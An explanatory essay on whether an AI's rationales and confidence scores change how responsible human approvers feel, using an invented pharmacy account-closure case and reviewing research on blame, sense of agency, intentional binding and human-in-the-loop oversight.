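# Do AI explanations change how responsible human approvers feel?

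## What does it mean for an approver to feel responsible?

Many AI systems need an approver for certain steps. The approver is a person who must accept or reject an AI's recommendation, or an AI agent's proposed action, before it takes effect. An AI agent carries out actions itself, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. It asks for permission through an approval prompt, a message that lets the person allow or refuse the action. Some prompts contain little more than the action, while others add a reason for it or a number showing the system's confidence level. Experiments can test whether those additions change how responsible the approver feels, but psychologists, philosophers and lawyers use the word "responsible" for different things, and the experiments are hard to understand until those meanings are distinguished.

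Approval prompts in current products can be very short. The documentation for Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, shows one with a description ("Run the test suite"), the command, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and four possible answers, one of which lets similar commands run in future without asking. The description covers what the command does but not the agent's reason for running it, and there is no confidence score. Higher stakes call for more care, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, issued by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in January 2026, recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making payments.

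### An approval that goes wrong

In an invented case, Dana manages the office of a pharmacy that delivers repeat prescriptions. An AI agent that cleans up the customer database asks her to approve closing 412 accounts. The prompt includes a reason (none of these customers has signed in for 24 months) and a confidence score of 96%. Dana approves. Nine of the customers order by telephone and have never signed in. Their deliveries stop, and one of the nine, a man with a heart condition, is hospitalized after six days without his tablets.

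Dana's prompt held three kinds of information:

- A **recommendation** is the AI's statement of what to do or decide, without reasons: "Close these 412 accounts."
- A **rationale** is a stated reason for the AI's output, in words, pictures or weighted features: "No sign-ins for 24 months."
- A **confidence score** is the AI's stated probability or degree of certainty that its output is right: "96% confident."

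An explanation can be a rationale or a confidence score, and the difference matters here. Dana could have checked the rationale against her own knowledge that some older customers telephone. The score gave her nothing to check, and it was ambiguous. If it applied to each account separately and was accurate, she should have expected about 16 wrong closures among the 412. If it applied to the whole batch, it meant a 4% chance that at least one closure was wrong.

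### What Dana feels, and what others do about it

| Term | Meaning | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | How morally responsible a person judges themselves to be for a decision or its outcome | "Closing those accounts was my decision." |
| Self-blame | How much blame a person assigns to themselves after harm has occurred | "I should have opened the list." |
| Sense of agency | The experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, their effects | She clicks, and the closures feel like something she did. |
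| Assigned blame | How much blame other people put on the approver | The patient's daughter thinks Dana is at fault. |
| Accountability | The expectation that one will have to justify a decision to someone | Dana knows that her manager reviews the approval log. |
| Legal liability | A duty in law to pay or accept a penalty for the harm | A court orders the pharmacy, or Dana, to pay damages. |

Small changes to the story can separate any of these from the others. When she clicks, Dana may regard the decision as entirely hers, though there is no harm yet to blame herself for. If harm follows, she may still regard the decision as hers but not blame herself, because she thinks nobody in her place could have known. The sense of agency is different because it is an experience. Researchers measure it with rating scales or infer it from intentional binding, a shortening of the perceived time between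 a voluntary action and its effect. If the accounts close as soon as she clicks, Dana may feel vividly that she did it and still think the choice was really the software company's. If the agent holds the job until midnight, the click may feel like paperwork, but she may still feel responsible.

Other people's blame can differ from how responsible an approver feels. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes privately judging that someone is to blame from publicly saying so. The daughter may blame Dana and never tell her. Colleagues may assure Dana that it was not her fault while she goes on blaming herself, as victims of severe accidents often do when they believe they could have prevented what happened. Accountability starts earlier than either kind of blame. If Dana expects an audit, she is accountable for hundreds of approvals that hurt nobody. If nobody logs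 her approvals, she may not expect to have to justify them, yet be blamed anyway. Legally, the pharmacy's insurer may pay while everyone holds Dana at fault, or a court may find her liable for something she never felt she controlled.

How responsible Dana feels does not settle whether she is morally responsible. She can feel guilty about something she couldn't control, or feel nothing about something she should have stopped.

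Researchers have not always kept these apart either. Malle and colleagues leave "responsibility" out of their theory, calling it "a hopelessly equivocal concept". They cite one research team that told participants moral responsibility meant how much someone deserved blame, and another that told them blame meant how much someone should be held morally responsible. Other studies have used "responsibility" to mean causing an event, intending it, or having had a duty to prevent it. When Dana says she feels responsible, she could mean any of these, or only that customer accounts are part of her job.

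### When an approver is responsible in fact

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces both to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*: the action must originate in the person, and the person must not be ignorant of what they are doing. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, apply both conditions to someone overseeing a delivery drone. The causal condition requires that the overseer caused the crash or contributed to it. The epistemic condition requires that the overseer understood why the drone crashes and how someone could have prevented the crash.

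Dana easily meets the causal condition, since the accounts stayed open until she clicked. Coeckelbergh's stronger version requires a sufficient degree of control, and whether she had it depends partly on how the prompt worked. Suppose the agent would have closed the accounts anyway after ten minutes without an answer, or would only have repeated the prompt if she refused. Her click would still have been a cause, but she would have had little control over whether the accounts were closed.

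The epistemic condition is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion. If they had no reason to expect one, it is doubtful that they are blameworthy, even though they caused it. An approve button can be a switch of this kind. On a widely held view, though, a person can meet the condition without foreseeing the likely consequences, as long as they could and should have been aware of them. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio combines these elements in the principle that if someone is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the relevant epistemic conditions hold, then that person is also responsible for Y. If X is the approval and Y is the missed tablets, most of the argument about Dana is about whether the epistemic conditions hold. One argument for putting reasons on a prompt is that they help to meet those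 conditions.

Suppose Dana never opened the list of accounts. Does her ignorance excuse her? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the aircraft's control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. The pilot is blameworthy if she is to blame for not knowing, but philosophers disagree about when that is so. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy trace all such blame back to a moment when the person did something she believed was wrong. On their view, Dana is to blame only if at some point she thought "I ought to look at that list" and didn't, and someone clicking through her twentieth prompt of the morning may never have that thought. Critics such as William FitzPatrick ask instead whether the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance.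 Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy's view would excuse a great many habitual approvers. It would also overturn most everyday judgements of blame, which its defenders accept.

Luck also complicates responsibility. Another office manager could approve the same prompt just as hastily but happen to have no telephone customers. Dana would then be responsible for a man's illness and the other manager would not, but philosophers disagree about whether Dana is more blameworthy. Zimmerman holds that people who act from the same motives are equally blameworthy, while Nathan Hanna and Robert Hartman defend the view that luck can make a difference. Self-blame, as defined above, begins only after harm occurs, so studies of it can include only unlucky approvers.

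### How people arrive at blame

Philosophical conditions concern what Dana deserves. Malle and colleagues set out to describe what people do when they judge her, and their path model of blame runs as follows:

1. The observer notices that an event violated a norm. Here, a patient went without medicine that he had ordered.
2. The observer decides that some person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may feel angry or sad, but has no one to blame.
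3. The observer judges whether that person brought the event about intentionally.
4. If so, the observer considers the person's reasons. Blame is minimal where the reasons justify the act and greatest where they do not.
5. If the event was unintentional, the observer asks whether the person should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the person could have (capacity). Blame requires both.

Dana's case ends at the fifth step. She meant to approve the closures, but nobody supposes she meant to leave a patient without tablets. Obligation is usually quick to establish because it comes with a role, and the office manager is in charge of accounts. Capacity is harder to establish. Dana was physically able to stop the closures, because she could have pressed the refuse button, but capacity also depends on whether she could have foreseen the harm, and the rationale affects how people judge that.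 The prompt mentioned sign-ins and Dana knew that some customers telephone, so one observer can say she had enough information to foresee the harm. Another may find the same rationale so sensible that no careful person would have questioned it. The path model therefore doesn't predict whether a rationale will generally raise or lower blame. The effect should depend on what people think the approver could have noticed, and Dana's judgement of herself should depend on the same thing.

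The evidence for the model is decent but uneven. In one set of studies, participants read about norm violations and could ask any question. They asked mainly about causes first, then about intention once they knew a person was the cause, and then about reasons if the act was intentional. For unintentional events, they often asked whether the person could have prevented the outcome, though they also asked about background details and other people's involvement. In a companion set, participants accepted or declined offers of information, and their choices followed the same order even when they had two seconds to respond. Direct evidence on obligation is sparse because most studies hold it constant, and the first comprehensive tests came from the laboratory of the researchers who proposed the model. *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014), a commentary on the theory,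 raised cases that may be exceptions to standard models of blame.

### Sharing responsibility and handing it over

Dana may also play down her own part in the harm before anyone else has judged her. The psychologist Albert Bandura studied this as moral disengagement, the ways people switch off the self-condemnation that would normally restrain them from harmful conduct. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes two that obscure a person's own causal part. Diffusion of responsibility spreads it among several people, and displacement of responsibility assigns it to an authority. Dana diffuses responsibility if she reasons that a software firm built the agent, the IT department installed it and she only clicked. She displaces it if she reasons that the system told her to click. Bandura's *Selective Moral Disengagement*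 (2002) treats both as ways perpetrators minimise their role.

Diffusion became a standard idea in social psychology through John Darley and Bibb Latané's bystander experiments of the late 1960s, in which people were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed others also knew about it. Psychology Notes HQ's *How Good People Justify Bad Acts* illustrates displacement with the familiar example of Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which participants gave what they believed were painful electric shocks and attributed responsibility to the experimenter. Dana's position is different because, as the approver, she formally has authority over the agent. If she displaces responsibility onto it, she is deferring to something that cannot proceed without her permission. A score of 96% might encourage her to do that, and so might knowing that her employer chose the software.

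She may also be partly right. Coeckelbergh uses "many hands" for the many people who contribute to what a technology does, and "many things" for the sensors, programs and other components that also contribute. Whoever decided that an account without sign-ins is inactive made a mistake before Dana did. Sharing responsibility becomes disengagement only when she underestimates her own part. Assigning responsibility to the agent itself is harder to defend. Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible agents, and if that is correct, no one holds the responsibility Dana assigns to the software.

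### Why there is a person in the loop

Whether approvers feel responsible matters to designers, because an approval step is often there so that someone answers for the outcome. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), describes the roles that a human can play in an automated decision. Some humans are there to slow the system down, some mainly to keep their jobs, and others so that somebody is legally liable or morally responsible. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy AI agents and the humans who oversee those agents "remain accountable". Faas and colleagues treat genuine moral responsibility as the reason for human oversight. If they are right, an approval prompt has failed if the approver doesn't feel responsible, even when the decision turns out well.

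The opposite failure is to blame a person who lacked the power to change the outcome. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold a human responsible who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, such as a physician who uses software that only supplies information. They contrast this with the "liability sponge", M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who absorbs legal and moral liability, sometimes with no real ability to affect the outcome. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" compares the human operator to the part of a car that crushes to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system's reputation and shields the people who designed, bought and deployed it. Crootof and colleagues report that US judges regularly attribute liability for accidents involving robots to a human in the loop. *Formalising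 Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites the researcher Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies generally fail to fix flawed government algorithms, while lending them legitimacy and protecting vendors and agencies from accountability.

Dana had the power to refuse, but it is less clear whether she had the information and the time. That depends on things she did not choose: whether the prompt let her open the list of names, what anyone had told her about how the agent defines "inactive", and how many other prompts were waiting.

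## How is felt responsibility measured?

Researchers can ask an approver to rate how responsible they feel or, since the feeling can't be observed directly, try to infer something about it from how the approver perceives time. These methods sometimes give opposite results, so a finding that AI "reduces responsibility" depends a good deal on which method the researchers used.

### Ratings

The simplest method is an agreement scale. The participant reads a statement such as "I am responsible for this decision" and picks a number, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Some researchers ask a question instead. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) asked "How responsible did you feel for the outcomes of your action?" and had participants move a cursor between "not responsible at all" and "fully responsible". A single score means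 little, because one person's 5 may be another's 6. Researchers therefore interpret the difference between conditions, such as prompts with and without a rationale.

Small differences in wording can change what a rating measures. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) had participants rate a statement beginning "I caused" from 1 to 99. An approver could give such a statement 99 and still deny being responsible for what followed.

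A slider from 0 to 100 can also divide responsibility between the person and the AI, so that 70 gives the person 70% and the AI 30%. The person's share can change even when they feel just as responsible as before. Suppose Dana would rate both herself and the agent at 80 out of 100 on separate scales, and would therefore put herself at 50 on the slider. If a detailed rationale then made the agent look more like a real decision-maker, she might raise its rating to 100 and leave her own at 80. Her share would drop to 44.

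Researchers who study self-blame usually need a harmful outcome, and they usually have to invent one. The participant reads a story like Dana's, imagines being her, and rates how much they would blame themselves. This method lets the experimenter change only the prompt while keeping the harm the same, but the rating is a forecast of self-blame. If participants judge Dana as onlookers instead, the same scale measures assigned blame, which some experimenters test by letting onlookers pay to punish her.

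Ratings of control measure the sense of agency. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) used a slider from 1 ("No Control") to 100 ("Full Control"). In one condition of its first experiment, participants only watched a circle stop growing by itself. They still rated their control over the outcome at 32 on average, so people without control do not reliably choose the bottom of such a scale.

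### Intentional binding

Psychologists call ratings explicit measures, because the participant knows what the question is about. Intentional binding is an implicit measure. The participant presses a key, hears a tone after a short delay, and estimates how long the delay was. In a comparison condition, the computer presses the key and the participant only watches. The numbers below are invented but realistic averages for one participant.

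| Who presses the key | Actual delay | Estimated delay | Error | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computer | 500 ms | 450 ms | −50 ms | (baseline) |
| The participant, choosing freely | 500 ms | 400 ms | −100 ms | 50 ms |
| The participant, following an AI's recommendation | 500 ms | 420 ms | −80 ms | 30 ms |

This participant underestimates the delay even when the computer presses the key, so the raw error shows little about their sense of agency. Binding is the additional underestimation when the participant presses the key, which is 50 ms after a free choice and 30 ms after a recommendation. A researcher who trusts the measure would conclude that the recommendation weakened the sense of agency, without having asked the participant about control or responsibility.

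Measured effects are about this size. Spaccasassi, Cenka and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, varied the delay between 100 and 900 ms. Their 70 participants underestimated it by an average of 205 ms after their own clicks and 164 ms after automatic ones, a difference of 41 ms. Other experimenters ask participants to hold down a key for as long as the delay seemed, or to report where a rotating clock hand stood when they acted and when they heard the tone.

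The method rests on the finding that after a voluntary action people perceive the interval as shorter than it was, and after an involuntary one as longer (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*). Critics doubt that the intention causes the shortening, because pressing a key differs from watching a screen in other ways too. For example, the person moves, and movement itself can distort the perception of time. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding – Merely A Procedural Confound?*, therefore had participants press a key and then see a colour change in both conditions. In one, the colours had already been changing at random, so the last change seemed unrelated to the key press. Participants felt responsible for the change only where their key press had caused it, but binding was no stronger there. *Intentional Binding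 Without Intentional Action*, a virtual-reality experiment, found equal binding with and without an intentional action once the researchers had matched what people saw and when.

Binding is also a poor measure of how responsible a particular approver feels, because group averages hide differences between people. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 participants in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another had an average shift, for either the action or the outcome, opposite to the direction the theory predicts.

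### When the two kinds of measure disagree

Le and colleagues used both kinds of measure in the same task. A circle grew on the screen, and participants pressed the space bar to stop it before it turned red. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red. They worked alone in some blocks and with "Bobby", a program with a smiling avatar, in others. Bobby could also stop the circle, and the researchers had set it to respond on 30% of trials. The analysis covered only trials in which the participant had stopped the circle, so any loss of control did not come from trials in which Bobby stopped it first.

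| | Alone | With Bobby | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated control, experiment 1 (123 people) | 69 | 63 | 0.28 |
| Rated control, experiment 2 (102 people) | 72 | 62 | 0.58 |
| Reproduced delay ÷ actual delay, experiment 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Reproduced delay ÷ actual delay, experiment 2 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.28 |

A lower ratio means stronger binding. With Bobby, participants said they had less control, but the implicit measure suggested a stronger sense of agency. All four differences were statistically significant. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The second experiment added blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act. Participants rated their control at 70 in those blocks, about the same as when they were alone, so they felt less in control because Bobby might step in, not because he was present. The binding results are less clear, because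 the ratio when Bobby only watched was 0.87, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

Le and colleagues think both measures are valid but capture different things. In their view, ratings reflect how people consciously attribute responsibility, which they share out when somebody else could have acted. Binding reflects a more basic link between an action and its effect, and it may have grown stronger because participants working with Bobby chose to act when they could have left the job to him. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask anyone about responsibility, so the claim about attribution is an interpretation of control ratings.

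The evidence for the binding result is also weaker. Combined across the two experiments, it only just reached the researchers' own threshold for support, whereas the evidence for lower rated control was overwhelming. Participants did the task online, where *Method matters* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2026) found that typing an estimate of the interval and reproducing it gave different and often opposing patterns. Le and colleagues used reproduction throughout, so a change of method cannot explain the difference between working alone and working with Bobby, but typed estimates might not have shown that difference. In an aircraft simulator experiment described in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, binding grew weaker as the system took over more of deciding on, setting and executing a command, so an artificial partner can apparently either strengthen or weaken binding. In *Influence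 of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), a study of military cadets, an implicit measure rose in morally difficult situations, while reported responsibility fell when an AI took part.

Bobby also differs from an agent that asks for approval, because he could act without permission. The lower control ratings with him are therefore better evidence about supervising an agent that sometimes acts on its own than about answering approval requests.

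### Does feeling in control predict feeling responsible?

These disputes would matter less if the sense of agency reliably predicted felt responsibility, because researchers could then use whichever measure was convenient. *Feelings of responsibility and temporal binding* (Dewey, 2024) is the most direct test of this. Participants either heard two tones or pressed a key that produced a tone. They then either estimated the interval between the two events or rated how responsible they felt for what they had heard. Dewey varied how involved participants were and how much choice they had. Both changes affected felt responsibility more than they affected the interval estimates, and the two measures followed different patterns across two experiments. Dewey concludes that interval estimates may not be a reliable proxy for feelings of responsibility.

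The experiment by Caspar and colleagues is a useful addition because it tested an action that people can be morally responsible for, unlike producing a tone. Participants could give another person mildly painful electric shocks for £0.05 each, sometimes choosing freely and sometimes under orders. Among the 25 people who did this in a brain scanner, average felt responsibility fell from 855 to 316 units under orders, while binding hardly changed (73 ms and 74 ms). Someone looking only at the binding scores would have concluded that orders made no difference. Still, people whose felt responsibility fell further also tended to show a larger drop in binding. The correlation was 0.38, so differences in one accounted for about 14% of the differences in the other.

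Ratings of control are also a poor substitute for ratings of responsibility. In *Explicit Sense of Agency Ratings Capture Distinct Constructs*, Gutzeit, Forster and colleagues had people choose between pie charts or gave them one without a choice. The size of each coloured field showed the probability of an outcome. Ratings of control, predictability and responsibility correlated only moderately. Responsibility ratings varied the most, and the features of the task explained them least. Giving approvers more control may therefore raise their control ratings while changing their felt responsibility much less.

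Spaccasassi and colleagues' work is sometimes relevant to this question, but they measured sense of agency rather than felt responsibility. They found that people with a stronger sense of agency judged accidental harm by others more strictly, and described this as a link with feelings of responsibility for one's own actions. However, they asked participants whether their click had caused a sound, not how responsible they felt. The correlation for the implicit measure was with the raw errors after participants' own clicks. The paper reports no significant correlation for the binding score, which subtracts the baseline.

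### Approving as a decision

Dana makes the same click to close 412 accounts as to run a test suite. The click takes no skill, and how well she performs it has nothing to do with whether she should have approved. If she refuses by leaving the prompt unanswered, she makes no movement, though she may have decided something important. The effects of her decision may also come hours later, whereas researchers typically measure binding over delays of less than a second. Limerick and colleagues caution that the measure may not suit much slower interactions.

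Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes measuring agency at three levels. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing an external effect ("I closed those accounts"). Action-level agency is the experience of initiating or controlling a movement ("I clicked"). Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it ("I chose to close them"), which a person can have without moving. Kong argues that research has concentrated on outcomes and, to a lesser extent, movements, and has almost never measured the decision level separately. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower ratings of decision-level agency but leave outcome-based measures unchanged, and suggests testing this by comparing choices that people make themselves with choices they adopt after an AI has strongly suggested them.

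If the prediction is correct, a binding study could find no effect of an AI's recommendation even though approvers no longer felt that the decision was theirs. This remains a prediction. Kong's definition also needs some adjustment for approvers, because it combines originating a plan with committing to it, and an approval prompt separates the two. The agent originated the plan to close the accounts, but Dana could still commit to it, either after careful thought or with a reflexive click. A single rating of "I decided" would mix up whose idea it was with how firmly she committed to it, so researchers could ask about each separately.

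### Weaknesses that recur

Much of the evidence on blame comes from studies that ask participants to imagine causing harm. Someone who imagines approving a fatal mistake doesn't have to face the patient's family or risk losing a job, and so has little reason to make excuses. Real self-blame could be stronger than participants predict, or weaker if people protect themselves once the harm is real. Experiments with circles and tones don't ask participants to imagine harm, but they avoid this only by removing almost everything that could make someone feel morally responsible. Caspar and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception because it used shocks.

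These studies seldom test people who approve things for a living. Spaccasassi and colleagues tested mostly students, and Le and colleagues paid online volunteers £2.70 each. Unlike Dana, these participants have no professional duty towards the outcome. Training may also matter. Earlier experiments on obeying orders had tested civilians, and *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared civilians with military personnel because the two groups might experience orders differently.

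Many studies also rely on a single question about responsibility, so researchers can't tell which meaning of "responsible" a participant had in mind. Asking several questions lets researchers check whether the answers are consistent, and misreading one question then affects the result less.

Finally, some researchers treat "the AI is responsible" as the reverse of "I am responsible". In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who attributed more responsibility to an AI were more likely to involve it in deciding how much money to give someone else. The paper suggests that AI offers an easy way to offload personal moral responsibility, but a rating of the AI's responsibility doesn't show that people felt less of their own. If an approver rates both statements 6 out of 7, reversing the AI rating turns it into a 2. The average is then 4, the same as for someone with no opinion,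 even though the approver reported feeling responsible.

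## Does acting on an AI recommendation make people feel less responsible?

An AI's rationale or confidence score normally comes with a recommendation, so any effect it has is in addition to the effect of the recommendation itself. People tend to report less responsibility when they decide with an AI's help than when they decide alone, but they claim a larger share of it than they would alongside a human colleague. In the most detailed experiment, how responsible people felt depended on whether the AI left them anything to choose.

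### Compared with deciding alone

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators on a battlefield. They decided whether to attack, considering the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. One of the three types of trial was morally difficult. The cadets completed one block without AI support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

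In the difficult trials, the AI's input influenced what the cadets decided. They also reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI. A conservative AI gives a cadet little excuse for attacking, so the drop probably doesn't come only from cadets using the AI as an excuse to attack. The rise in the implicit measure of agency, mentioned earlier, came from comparing difficult trials with the other types, not work with and without an AI, so it isn't evidence that AI support strengthens the sense of agency. Cadets train for a chain of command, so civilians may react differently to advice from a machine.

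Feeling less responsible can be an accurate judgement. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested people who made classifications with help from an automated system. A mathematical model predicted how much the human contributed to the result, based on how well the person and the system could each detect what they were looking for. Participants rated themselves less responsible when the system was better and more responsible when they were better themselves. These ratings matched their actual contribution quite closely.

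Contribution in this sense is narrower than moral responsibility. If the agent is much better than Dana at finding inactive accounts, her review adds little to the accuracy of a typical batch, but she is still the only one who can stop a bad batch. An approver who notices that the system is usually right may correctly conclude that she contributes less than she thought, then wrongly conclude that the decision is no longer hers.

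In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, participants who had followed an AI's reasoning on moral questions described it as a guide and did not feel they had given up their agency. One said, "I felt that the authorship was mine." These participants had read the AI's reasons as well as its answer, and people who have just changed their minds may be reluctant to admit how much the AI influenced them. Their accounts are also compatible with the cadets' ratings, since a person can feel a little less responsible and still regard the decision as their own.

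### When the AI leaves one option

Faas and colleagues varied how much choice the AI left to the person. Their 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Towards the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem such as strong wind, a failing propeller or an obstacle. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six actions: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a named place. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

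The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group could choose from all six actions. For the other three, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available, depending on the group. In each of the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. After each decision, participants explained their choice in writing and learned what had happened to the drone. In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a crash to judge. Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

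Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. An AI could therefore reduce six options to two without a detectable loss of felt responsibility, although groups of about 70 people may be too small to detect a small loss. The overall effect was large. The number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in ranked ratings of participants' own responsibility, about 21% for ratings of having caused the crash or been able to prevent it, and 7% for ratings of having understood or foreseen it. These percentages are calculated from the published test statistics. The last two sets of ratings correspond to the causal and epistemic conditions for moral responsibility, and people with one option rated themselves lower on both.

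The final emergency makes these ratings harder to interpret, because nobody could have saved the drone. Participants with six options felt more responsible for the outcome than participants with one, although they had no more power over it. They could believe that a better choice had been available, whereas participants with one option knew there was nothing else they could have tried. The appearance of choice changed how responsible participants felt. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", options that cannot change anything, and argue that such oversight should not satisfy the law.

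The groups also had different results before the last crash. Participants who had one option and selected it had saved every drone, because the AI had always left them the right action. Participants with more options had often chosen wrongly and crashed. People whose first failure came after nine successes, on the AI's only suggestion, had reason to see it as the AI's mistake, while those who had already picked several wrong actions had more reason to suspect themselves. The experiment can't separate the effect of these earlier results from the effect of having more choice.

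It is also unclear whether the one-option group held the AI more responsible. According to the abstract, judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. The results section also shows no change for the developer, but it shows a significant overall effect for the AI, including a difference between the one-option and six-option groups. That effect accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks. If the one-option group did shift responsibility to the AI, it was probably a small part of what they no longer felt themselves. A slider that divides responsibility between person and machine would have hidden this, because any drop for the person would have appeared as an equal rise for the machine.

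Most approval prompts also offer one proposed action and the right to refuse it. Claude Code's prompt lists four answers but proposes a single command. Most approvers therefore seem to be in the group that felt least responsible, but how far the result carries over depends on what refusing achieves. In the drone task, rejecting every action could not solve the problem, so refusing was just another way to fail. Dana's prompt also proposed only one action, but she had a real alternative, because refusing would have kept 412 accounts open with almost no downside. The experiment is more informative about approvers whose refusal only brings the same prompt back, or who must say yes before a deadline to avoid something worse.

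Participants refused in fewer than 2% of 2,800 decisions. The figures for the four groups add up to 50 refusals, but the paper's discussion gives 44. People with one option refused 22 times, twice as often as those with two or six. The AI had left the correct action available in all of the first nine emergencies, so the low rate doesn't prove that people approved carelessly.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports other results from the same participants. Those with one option decided faster, found the work less meaningful and made more correct decisions. Having fewer options did not significantly improve accuracy in any other group, so the only group that performed better was also the one that felt less responsible. The 2026 paper concludes that if safety improves only when the human has nothing left to decide, it is unclear why the law should require a human.

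Repetition also mattered. After the first emergency, the groups' ratings of their autonomy did not differ reliably. By the last, people with a single option rated their autonomy half a point to a point lower on a seven-point scale than the other groups did. The researchers asked about responsibility only once, after the tenth emergency, so people with one option may have felt just as responsible as everyone else after the first. If so, an experiment with a single prompt would miss the loss of responsibility that an approver feels over a week of prompts.

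Orders from a human have a similar effect. In *Only giving orders?*, people who freely chose whether to give someone an electric shock rated their responsibility at 89% on average, and people following orders rated theirs at 41%. Participants also acted as commanders, who chose freely but had someone else press the key. They rated their responsibility in that role at 81.5%, not significantly lower than when they chose and acted themselves. Letting someone else carry out the act therefore reduced felt responsibility much less than losing the choice did. An approver who can refuse is in some ways like the commander, but the commander thinks of the action and the approver only agrees to it. None of these experiments isolated how much that difference matters.

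### Compared with a human partner

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, in which people held the human *more* responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. No participant imagined working alone, so this does not necessarily contradict the findings above.

Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The second member was either an AI system or a colleague. An internal audit found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the story did not reveal which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. Higher numbers meant more responsibility for themselves or, in some versions, for the human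 employee they were reading about.

| Study | Person judged | With a human partner | With an AI partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Self | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another employee | 51.4 | 64.6 or 65.6 | 13.2 or 14.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Self | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Self | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |
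| 4 | Another employee, "Jo" | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |

Study 2 has two figures because the paper gives two values for one of its averages. Only studies 1 and 3 and half of study 4 measure how responsible people hold themselves. The other comparisons measure how responsible people hold someone else, so they belong with the findings on assigned blame.

All six differences are in the same direction, including for a filing error that only made another team work overtime. This makes a chance result somewhat less likely, though the first study's difference was small and only just significant. The researchers did not preregister the studies, which would have meant publicly committing to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. All four studies also used imagined stories about one kind of work, so participants could accept half the responsibility without facing any consequences.

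With a human partner, people gave themselves a little under half of the responsibility. With an AI partner, they gave themselves between 48 and 59, which is roughly half or slightly more. People therefore gave an AI a smaller share than they gave a human. But a larger share on a dividing slider need not mean a stronger feeling of responsibility, so the studies don't show that working with an AI makes anyone feel more responsible in absolute terms.

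In study 1, people's answers also varied more with an AI partner (a standard deviation of 33 points) than with a human one (24 points). Most people settled near the middle with a human colleague, but more of them seem to have taken nearly all the responsibility or very little with an AI. The average share of 48 may therefore describe few actual approvers.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people think of an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human seems to have more autonomy to question or override the result. In study 2, participants saw the human as having more autonomy relative to an AI than relative to a colleague, and this perception statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in responsibility. The researchers measured perceived autonomy only in that study, where participants judged somebody else, so its role in people's judgements of themselves is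 a guess. They also tested two rival explanations. Working with an AI did not significantly increase people's sense that their self-worth was under threat, and beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the effect.

Earlier evidence comparing machines with humans is mixed. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, cite a 2019 experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel that found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and human-machine teams. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that onlookers judging people who had followed advice shifted more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but only by two or three points out of 100.

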